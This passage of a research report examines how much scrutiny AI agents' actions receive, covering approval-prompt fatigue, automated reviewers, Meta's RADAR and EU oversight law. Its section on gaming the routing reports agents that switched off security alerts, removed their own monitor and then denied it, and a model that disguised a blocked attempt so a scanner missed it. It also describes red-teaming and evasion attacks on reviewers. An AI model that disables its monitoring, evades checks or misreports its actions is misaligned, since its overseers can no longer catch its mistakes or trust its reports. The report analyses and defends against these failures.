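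The case for a second opinion is stronger than that for longer reasoning, especially when the agent has misunderstood its situation. However, none of these experiments compares the two using equal resources.

### ChatGPT's switch to reasoning models

ChatGPT briefly sent high-stakes conversations to models that reason for longer. The service already had a router, which Fortune (2025) describes as switching to deeper reasoning when needed. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI explained that these models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and it cited tests in which they followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts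 better. Those tests don't show that longer reasoning leads to better replies to someone in distress.

Some users objected to being switched to another model. Willison (2025) reproduces a late-September statement in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "strong reactions" from people using GPT-4o, an older model. Turley said that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users who didn't ask might never know they had been switched.

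Many of the switches were probably false alarms, because such messages are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, even if a detector caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other messages, about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

On October 3, about a month after the announcement, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and began sending these conversations there instead, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The company said Instant now handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking and could help people sooner. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the updated model's score on difficult mental health conversations at 0.926, up from 0.273 in August. OpenAI had built this test from cases its models were handling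 badly, so the rise exaggerates the improvement in ordinary use. Neither publication gives GPT-5 Thinking's score, so outsiders can't check whether the two models performed equally well.

In December, OpenAI also stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest plans to a reasoning model for other questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* criticises the decision and argues that the company should have taught people why a slower answer can be better. A month later, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time for paying users because they preferred faster responses.

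OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes giving the model more information through short notes about earlier warning signs, which it can consult when a later conversation raises a serious concern. With these updates, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in tests on suicide and self-harm and by 52% in tests on harm to others.

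For ChatGPT, training a fast model for a known kind of high-stakes case seems to have replaced longer reasoning. A company could do the same for common dangers such as database deletions. This would be harder for unfamiliar actions because there are no earlier cases to train on.

### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would have the same model judge the same high-stakes actions at several reasoning budgets. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) has a similar design. It tests eight models on the same 285 dilemmas at each of their effort settings and measures how often they put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the consequences. More effort reduced this tendency in several models, but the trend was not consistent across all eight. However, the dilemmas involve choosing between two outcomes, not deciding on a tool call in the middle of a task.

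Shang and colleagues' 1,249 test cases would be a good starting point for a test. The cases stop at the moment of decision, many come in pairs with and without a safe option, and the scoring separates noticing a risk from acting safely. Researchers would need to run them at four or five reasoning budgets, record how many tokens the model actually used, and ask it for the probability of harm. Including harmless versions of the same actions would show whether longer reasoning made the model more discerning or only more cautious. Spending the same money on a second model in one arm of the test would show whether longer reasoning or a second model is the better use of it.

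The test would also need about 370 dangerous actions at each reasoning budget to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 17% to 10%. Researchers would need somewhat fewer if they reused the same actions at every budget. Anthropic's published test of Claude Code's reviewer had 52 dangerous actions.

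## Human approval as the highest level of scrutiny

Many cascades end with a person. Claude Code hands decisions back to its user after repeated blocks, and Safety Sentry asks the user about actions it can't settle. The usual assumption is that a person is slow and expensive but makes better decisions than the earlier reviewers in the cascade.

A person has two advantages over a model. They may know facts that aren't in the conversation, such as which database customers are using, and only the user can say what the user permits. But these advantages don't help if the person approves a command without reading it.

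### How people answer approval prompts

In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, slightly below the 97% it reported in August. Since most commands are safe, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, according to Anthropic. People evidently do push back when they have something readable to review and don't have to review it every few seconds. But many of those users probably just wanted a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that people are good at spotting danger in plans.

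Many users bypass permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It's unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, but even in the second case, nearly a quarter of active users have rules that allow almost any command.

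*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. People tend to overstate their care in surveys, so they probably read requests less carefully than they reported.

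Of the practitioners surveyed, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These practitioners already scale their scrutiny to the stakes without a routing rule. To do this well, they need to see the stakes, which approval prompts often hide. Most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, according to Wang, Li and Tian's survey, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

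*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

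### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's most direct test of human approval was an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

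Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers became less careful as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed about the same.

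The breakdown also shows that a person would have added little to auto mode. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or 5%. They would have refused about 14% if their mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands that got past auto mode were also unusually hard for people to catch. Having both review every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to only 89.6%. With one harmful action in 1,000 and $2 per human check, as in the earlier examples, the human check would be worth its cost only if the harm exceeded about $350,000, compared with $134,000 in the estimate that assumed unrelated mistakes.

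The experiment has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, so they probably read less carefully than someone guarding their own company's live database would. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell whether everyone catches about one in seven or a few careful people catch nearly all. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands.

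Fatigue may not explain all of the decline from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might have been the fastest clickers.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It stood to benefit from a large gap and had some control over which commands counted as dangerous. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The experiment is strong evidence that auto mode beats a typical person clicking through prompts, but much weaker evidence that it beats a careful expert.

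### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing data, and had a model grade each one on the harm scale described earlier. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm (at least 7 out of 10) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

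Selection could explain some or all of this gap. Users chose their own mode at the time, and Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed that advice, the work most likely to damage a live database would have stayed under manual approval.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it depends on what triggers a flag. Suppose that 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions each include 63 with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Auto mode sessions might well be flagged more often for minor matters, since they tend to run longer without interruption. Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing the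 number of sessions and flags in each mode.

### A more favourable test, and rules set in advance

People did considerably better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

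Yan compared three groups. The first approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. The third wrote rules beforehand that set spending, sending, deleting and reading private data each to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
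| Person decides everything | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People caught 59.6% of the bad actions in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the conditions differed a lot. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were worth refusing, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

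The group that had the model's help is the closest to a cascade. The model escalated every overreaching action to a person, and people approved 46% of them. They saw fewer prompts than the group that reviewed everything and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but blocked no more. If the software had refused all ten escalated actions, it would have stopped every overreach, but it would also have blocked three actions the user needed.

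Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Someone who buys $12 of travel insurance at the assistant's suggestion may be glad to have it, and most participants approved a harmless call to the airport. A person's approval can give permission that the original request didn't. But Yan also asked participants beforehand what they would want. In 56 cases, a participant was later prompted about an action they had said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those they approved it.

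Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for offering few options between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that users barely control. Rules set in advance could fill that gap and spare users from making decisions when tired, but Yan's participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. For private data, "never" would have blocked every overreach without stopping anything useful, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well an arrangement protects them.

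### Habituation and automation bias

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, offers two main explanations for these failures. One is habituation, the main cause of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to something the more often they see it. Every time a user approves a prompt without reading it and nothing goes wrong, they learn that reading it was unnecessary, which is true for a typical prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) connects agents' prompts to older research on consent dialogs, which people tend to accept without much thought when they look like boilerplate.

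The other explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. A person may approve a command because the software gave no warning, or follow its advice even when their own information contradicts it. Unlike habituation, automation bias can occur on the first prompt of the day. It may also worsen as the software improves, because a reviewer who has rarely seen the software fail has little reason to check its recommendations.

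People also become absorbed in the task. Li and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied people using agents that an attacker had compromised. In the study, 75.3% of participants felt sure they could notice problems with an AI system, but participants noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in a medical task, which they rated the riskiest. One participant said they were focused on solving the problem and saw no risk alerts. Knowing the stakes were high was evidently not enough to make these people vigilant.

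These causes call for different remedies. Fewer prompts should reduce habituation but may do nothing for automation bias, and a person absorbed in a task may miss even a single warning. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates sessions in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were the important ones, and the ranking of policies changed with the assumed strength of fatigue. The simulation can't show how quickly real people tire, so a developer should measure this before choosing a policy.

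### Prompts that explain the consequences

Giving users better information when they approve an action may help more than prompting them less often. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into report.csv. When the agent asks several steps later to send report.csv to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the file contains more than the totals.

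Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
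| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the prompt for the invoice case explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The reader had to judge whether this was allowed.

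Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the true effect could be zero. People also answered more quickly than with the log and scored slightly higher on questions about what was happening.

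The better prompts also made people refuse more harmless requests, which matters when unsafe requests are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, then at the rates in the table, reviewers with the short description would refuse four or five of the unsafe requests and about 830 harmless ones. With the consequence prompt, they would refuse seven or eight unsafe requests and about 1,400 harmless ones. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably refuse far fewer of both kinds than the study's participants, who had good reason to be suspicious because half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

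The consequence prompt didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence prompt. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. With only 30 decisions for each version, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The software behind the prompt was more effective than the prompt. It records which files an agent made from which data, compares each proposed action with the user's instructions, and can block the action on its own. In attacks on two small open-weight agents, these checks cut the share of runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 43% to 5% for one agent and from 48% to 6% for the other, without any human decision. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120, and each check took about 24 milliseconds.

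However, the gate was tested under favourable conditions, with clear user instructions and complete records. When parts of the record were missing, the share of multi-step violations it detected fell from 86% to 64%. The agents completed only 77% of harmless tasks, because the gate blocked whatever it couldn't assess. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a person with an explanation of what is missing. This seems a better use of human attention than approving routine commands, since the person may know the missing fact.

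### How many prompts a day?

The number of prompts a reviewer sees equals the number of actions times the share the system escalates. This table assumes 10,000 actions a day, nearly all harmless, and 33 seconds per decision, which was the median time with Hossain and colleagues' consequence prompt. The escalation rates come from earlier sections.

| What a person reviews | Share escalated | Prompts a day | Time a day |
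|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100% | 10,000 | 92 hours |
| Everything that Claude Code's quick filter flags | 8.5% | 850 | 7.8 hours |
| Everything that needs to leave Codex's sandbox | 7.2% | 720 | 6.6 hours |
| Everything that Claude Code's full reviewer stops | 0.4% | 40 | 22 minutes |
| Only what Codex can't resolve after a denial | 0.03% | 3 | 2 minutes |

A full-time employee could just about review everything the quick filter flags, but probably not well. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 1% of the resulting approval prompts would be worth refusing, and Anthropic's testers were catching only 5% of dangerous actions after 50 prompts.

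A person can manage the 40 to 50 prompts a day that come with Claude Code's full reviewer, but can also release actions that the reviewer correctly stopped. If the person approved 46% of those actions, as Yan's participants did, four or five of the day's ten dangerous actions would remain blocked, instead of about eight. A company can avoid some of this damage by letting people overrule a block only after they have looked something up, such as the database's address.

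Reviewers' capacity also limits how far human review can scale. If one reviewer can answer 50 prompts a day attentively, the system can escalate at most 0.5% of 10,000 daily actions, or 0.05% of 100,000. A company whose agents take ten times as many actions therefore needs ten times as many reviewers, or an automated reviewer with a tenth of the false alarm rate.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta ran into this limit with code review, in which one engineer checks another's changes before they go live. Agents and other AI tools have helped its engineers write so much more code that reviewers can't keep up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, which approves low-risk changes automatically and sends the others to people.

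For most changes written by AI tools, RADAR applies three checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code that affects financial reporting. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a failure in a live service. Finally, a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Approved changes wait for a set period before they go live, so an engineer can still object.

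The risk threshold depends on where a change comes from. An automated coding routine must go 60 days without causing an incident before it can use RADAR at all. After that, its changes qualify if they are among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the routine has a good record. For changes written by people, the default is the safest 5%. Basing lighter review on a source's record is sensible, and most agents' routing rules don't do it.

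RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use without waiting for a human reviewer, handling up to 25,000 a day. RADAR-reviewed changes were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

These ratios mostly show that RADAR can find safe changes, not that it reviews them better than people would, because it picks the easiest cases and leaves the rest to humans. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at about a fourteenth of the rate of the riskiest 10%, even without review. Meta's experts examined the incidents caused by RADAR-reviewed changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That is better evidence, but the company's own staff made this judgment in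 hindsight.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people take several times as long. The 35% fall they report in median review time is more plausible.

The main benefit should be more time for engineers to review risky changes, but Adams and colleagues don't measure whether the human reviews improved. A company could test this by tracking whether reviewers find more faults in risky changes as their workload falls. Mistakes in code review are also easier to correct than mistakes in many decisions about agents' actions, since engineers can usually reverse a bad change.

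### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include some systems used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely.

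Article 14 therefore ties scrutiny to the stakes of the whole system rather than of each action. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk because of its purpose, whether it was opening a file or sending a rejection. A general coding agent would probably fall outside the category even if it could delete a company's live database. The text also doesn't require a person to approve every action in advance. A company could comply with automatic checks, monitoring and a stop button, provided people could oversee the system effectively.

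A much stricter provision covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. How much the second person helps depends on how attentive they are. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch about 25%.

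Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Most systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

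The law also mentions automation bias by name, requiring providers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The experiments above support this criticism. A hiring manager trained on automation bias but given 30 seconds for each decision will probably still click "approve".

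Regulators could check compliance with anything from a list of features to an experiment on how well the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff are trained, but discovering that reviewers catch one in seven errors would require an experiment, such as slipping known errors into their ordinary work.

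## Whether the routing can be gamed

Scaling scrutiny to stakes works only if attackers, agents and users can't easily avoid the scrutiny. The routing rule is an obvious target, because a dangerous action classed as minor never reaches the stronger reviewers. A filter that uses little compute is also usually easier to fool than a reasoning model or a person who investigates. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found that adding text to a query can change which model a router sends it to.

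### Four weaknesses

A dangerous action may look minor, a large harm may arrive in small steps, a reviewer may wrongly believe that the user gave permission, or reviewers may have too many cases to examine properly. An outside attacker, an agent pressing on with its task and a user who wants fewer interruptions can each cause all four:

| Weakness | Outside attacker | Agent pressing on | User avoiding interruptions |
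|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action classed as minor | Makes an attack look like an ordinary request | Switches off monitoring during a repair | Writes a rule that permits nearly everything |
| Harm split into steps | Spreads a theft over many small payments | Reaches a refused result by smaller steps | Divides a purchase to stay under an approval limit |
| Reviewer persuaded of permission | Plants a message that seems to come from the user | Treats a vague remark as consent | Gives blanket approval for anything similar |
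| Reviewers flooded | Sends many harmless but odd-looking requests | Keeps retrying a refused action | Runs more agents than they can supervise |

Two cases from October 2026 show how an action can look more routine than it is. An OpenAI agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system, after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI couldn't tell whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring. Either way, a routing rule should treat such actions as high-stakes, because weaker monitoring makes later mistakes harder to catch. Anthropic gives Claude Code's reviewer rules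 for blocking actions of this kind, such as disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions.

Users also weaken the rules. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code's command-line users with a rule pre-approving some shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks in June 2026. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without any limits.

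Harm split into steps can come from a model's persistence as well as a user's malice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised it so that the scanner no longer detected it. A user can also split up a harmful goal on purpose, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls a decomposition attack. Asking a person to approve the steps isn't a reliable remedy, because volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved about a quarter of multi-step violations even with the best prompts.

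*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether reviewers pay attention to permission by comparing identical requests in which only the evidence of permission differed. For example, a refund might be allowed under an active grant of authority but forbidden once that grant is withdrawn. The paper also used 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules, which forbade 448 of them. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, approved 261 of the forbidden requests, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B approved one. The larger model reasoned before answering and the smaller one didn't, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Nobody was trying to deceive either model, so an attacker would probably find the smaller one very easy to persuade.

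Adding a second reviewer with a veto stopped the larger model's one wrong approval, but it also blocked 171 of the 767 lawful requests. Jing and colleagues warn that users who face repeated false refusals may disable the reviewer or grant broader permissions.

An agent can also make an action look permitted by delegating it. When Claude Code's agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task at the handover, when the reviewer can still compare it with what the user asked for. The reviewer also checks the second agent's actions afterwards, but can then only add a warning.

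### Unfamiliar attacks behind a weak filter

In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) measured how well cascades catch kinds of attack that are new to the first check. They studied requests to websites rather than agents' tool calls, but in both cases a fast model has to choose which ones a slower reviewer will examine. They left one family of attacks at a time out of the data used for training and for setting thresholds, and let each system escalate about 5% of harmless requests.

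One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files that a website doesn't mean to share. Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, escalated 99% of these attacks when it read every request. Kisielewicz and colleagues then put cheaper filters in front of it, each of which forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic:

| Filter in front of Jev | Path traversal attacks escalated |
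|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Simple model based on fragments of text | 19% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on other attacks | 79% |
| Public set of fixed rules | 97% |

The strong reviewer was the same in every row, so the filters caused the losses. Testing ModernBERT only on attack families it had trained on would not have revealed the problem. On its own, ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of path traversal attacks when it had trained on that family and 55.4% when it hadn't.

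Jev alone escalated 98% of attacks against recently discovered vulnerabilities, but only 73% when the fixed rules were placed in front of it. This combination caught only 29% of those that bypassed a login, because they often look like ordinary use of the site. Jev's own results may be too favourable, since its training data may have included the older, public attacks. It did escalate all nine attacks in the test that became public after its release, though nine is a small sample.

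Attackers who can query a filter can also test attacks on it in advance. An automated search with access to Jev's scores got 43% of attacks past it. But Jev's answers vary, and when Kisielewicz and colleagues resubmitted the successful requests, Jev escalated them 60% of the time. Clef, a competing model, gave the same answer every time, so the 26% of attacks that got past it in a shorter search did so again on every later attempt. Escalating fewer requests also made evasion easier. When Jev could escalate only 0.1% of harmless traffic, the search found a way past it for every attack that Jev had initially caught.

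An attacker may prefer to flood the reviewer. If the slower reviewer can examine ten requests per second and the filter escalates 5% of ordinary traffic, it would take 200 ordinary requests per second to fill the reviewer's capacity. Clef escalated 97% of harmless requests that Kisielewicz and colleagues had altered to look unusual, so about ten of those per second would be enough. Refusing all requests that look unusual would turn away some real customers. A person reviewing an agent's actions can examine far fewer requests, so even a small flood could cause approval fatigue.

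### Attacking Claude Code's and Codex's reviewers

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company attacked Claude Code's automated reviewer, partly by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared successful attacks and recommendations with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then retested the reviewer, including on attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

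According to Anthropic, the reviewer's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the held-out set, the stronger version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, with the new misses offsetting more than a quarter of the gain from the newly caught attacks.

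The results on the held-out attacks are good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the attacks it had seen. But Apollo used the same held-out attacks on both versions, so the test doesn't show how the stronger version would do against someone who studied it and adapted. Anthropic also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

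OpenAI's testing is less informative. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, but don't give the number of attempts this took. They were working on fixes but don't expect this kind of reviewer ever to offer firm guarantees.

### Judging what an action does

Claude Code's reviewer can't be persuaded by the agent's explanations because they are hidden from it, but it may then miss a harmful purpose they would have revealed. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), monitors generally caught fewer malicious tasks without the agent's reasoning, although in rare cases reading it made them slightly worse. Anthropic found the opposite in its tests of overreach. The results may differ because some agents openly state a harmful plan, which helps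 a reviewer, while others make excuses for it, which can mislead one.

A developer can get some of both benefits by using one reviewer that sees only actions and can block them, and a separate monitor that reads the reasoning. This requires running two checks.

A reviewer is also harder to fool if it judges an action's effect instead of its wording. Claude Code's reviewer does this for scripts, and Anthropic tells it to treat a chain of commands as one action. Judging effects takes more information, such as who can see a file's destination. Apollo Research warns that giving a monitor too much information makes it slower and more expensive, and can expose it to prompt injection.

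A filter can seem to judge effects when it has really learned what attacks usually look like. Kisielewicz and colleagues took 62 attack requests and replaced only the harmful part of each with something legitimate. A version of ModernBERT trained on older attacks escalated 89% of these harmless copies. It had also caught 99% of the recent attacks, so its catch rate alone would have made it look excellent.

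### Limits on retries

An agent that can keep trying gives the reviewer many chances to make a mistake. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate refused a coding agent seven times as the agent tried different credentials. The agent reported this in its final message, so it was apparently persistent, not deceptive.

Claude Code's limit is three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent has a 43% chance of getting a dangerous action through in three attempts and a 98% chance in 20. The true chances are probably lower, because a reviewer that recognises a danger once is likely to recognise it again. But the agent may vary its approach, so a limit of 20 offers little protection against a determined agent.

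When Claude Code reaches the limit on blocks, it passes the decision to the user if one is present. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer did, so an attacker who deliberately triggered blocks might end up facing a weaker reviewer. However, a user who knows about the blocks would have good reason to be more careful than those testers. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the run, which is safer but leaves the work unfinished.

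### Cumulative risk budgets

A limit on refusals does not stop harmful steps that the reviewer approves. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks totals over a whole task. In one example, an injected instruction makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

Before a task begins, a language model turns the user's request into limits, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three emails. It also matches the task to similar past tasks, which supply a list of usual tools and normal levels of activity. The activity thresholds cover the total number of tool calls, the number that change something or contact outsiders, and the tokens used. Each threshold is the level that 95% of past harmless runs stayed below.

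Ordinary software then checks every call against these rules. It blocks calls that break the user's limits or use a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed an activity threshold, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, it cut rates of 47% to 63% to at most 1.4%. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as before when nobody was attacking them. Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and on the telecom tasks from the hardest benchmark. These are the attack success rates:

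| Controls in use | AgentDyn | Telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus list of usual tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus activity thresholds | 1.4% | 6.4% |

The controls on single actions provided most of the protection in both cases. Running totals added a lot on AgentDyn but little on the telecom tasks, perhaps because fewer of those attacks needed unusual amounts of activity. A budget can't stop a single disastrous action that stays within every limit.

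On the telecom tasks, RATION used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent. The activity thresholds are soft. Each time the agent exceeds one, that threshold rises by half, so that the software doesn't interrupt the agent constantly. If an agent starts with a threshold of 20 changes and continues after every warning, the threshold reaches about 150 after five warnings. For payments or deletions, a developer should use a hard limit instead.

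Du and colleagues also tested two kinds of automated attack that adapted to RATION. These succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time, compared with 64.5% and 42.2% against an undefended agent. Most of the successful attacks exploited the agent's tool descriptions, which RATION treats as genuine. When Du and colleagues restored trusted descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%.

### Why random checks deter when a known threshold doesn't

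Suppose a company reviews every payment above $500 and none below. Anyone who knows this can make improper payments of $100 without risk of review, however carefully the company checks the large ones. If the company also reviews some of the small payments at random, any of them might be caught.

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. Imagine that a cheat gains $100 from each improper payment that nobody notices and loses $900, perhaps in the form of a contract, if caught. The company loses $100 from each improper payment it misses, and each check costs it $2 and always finds the truth:

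| | Company checks | Company doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
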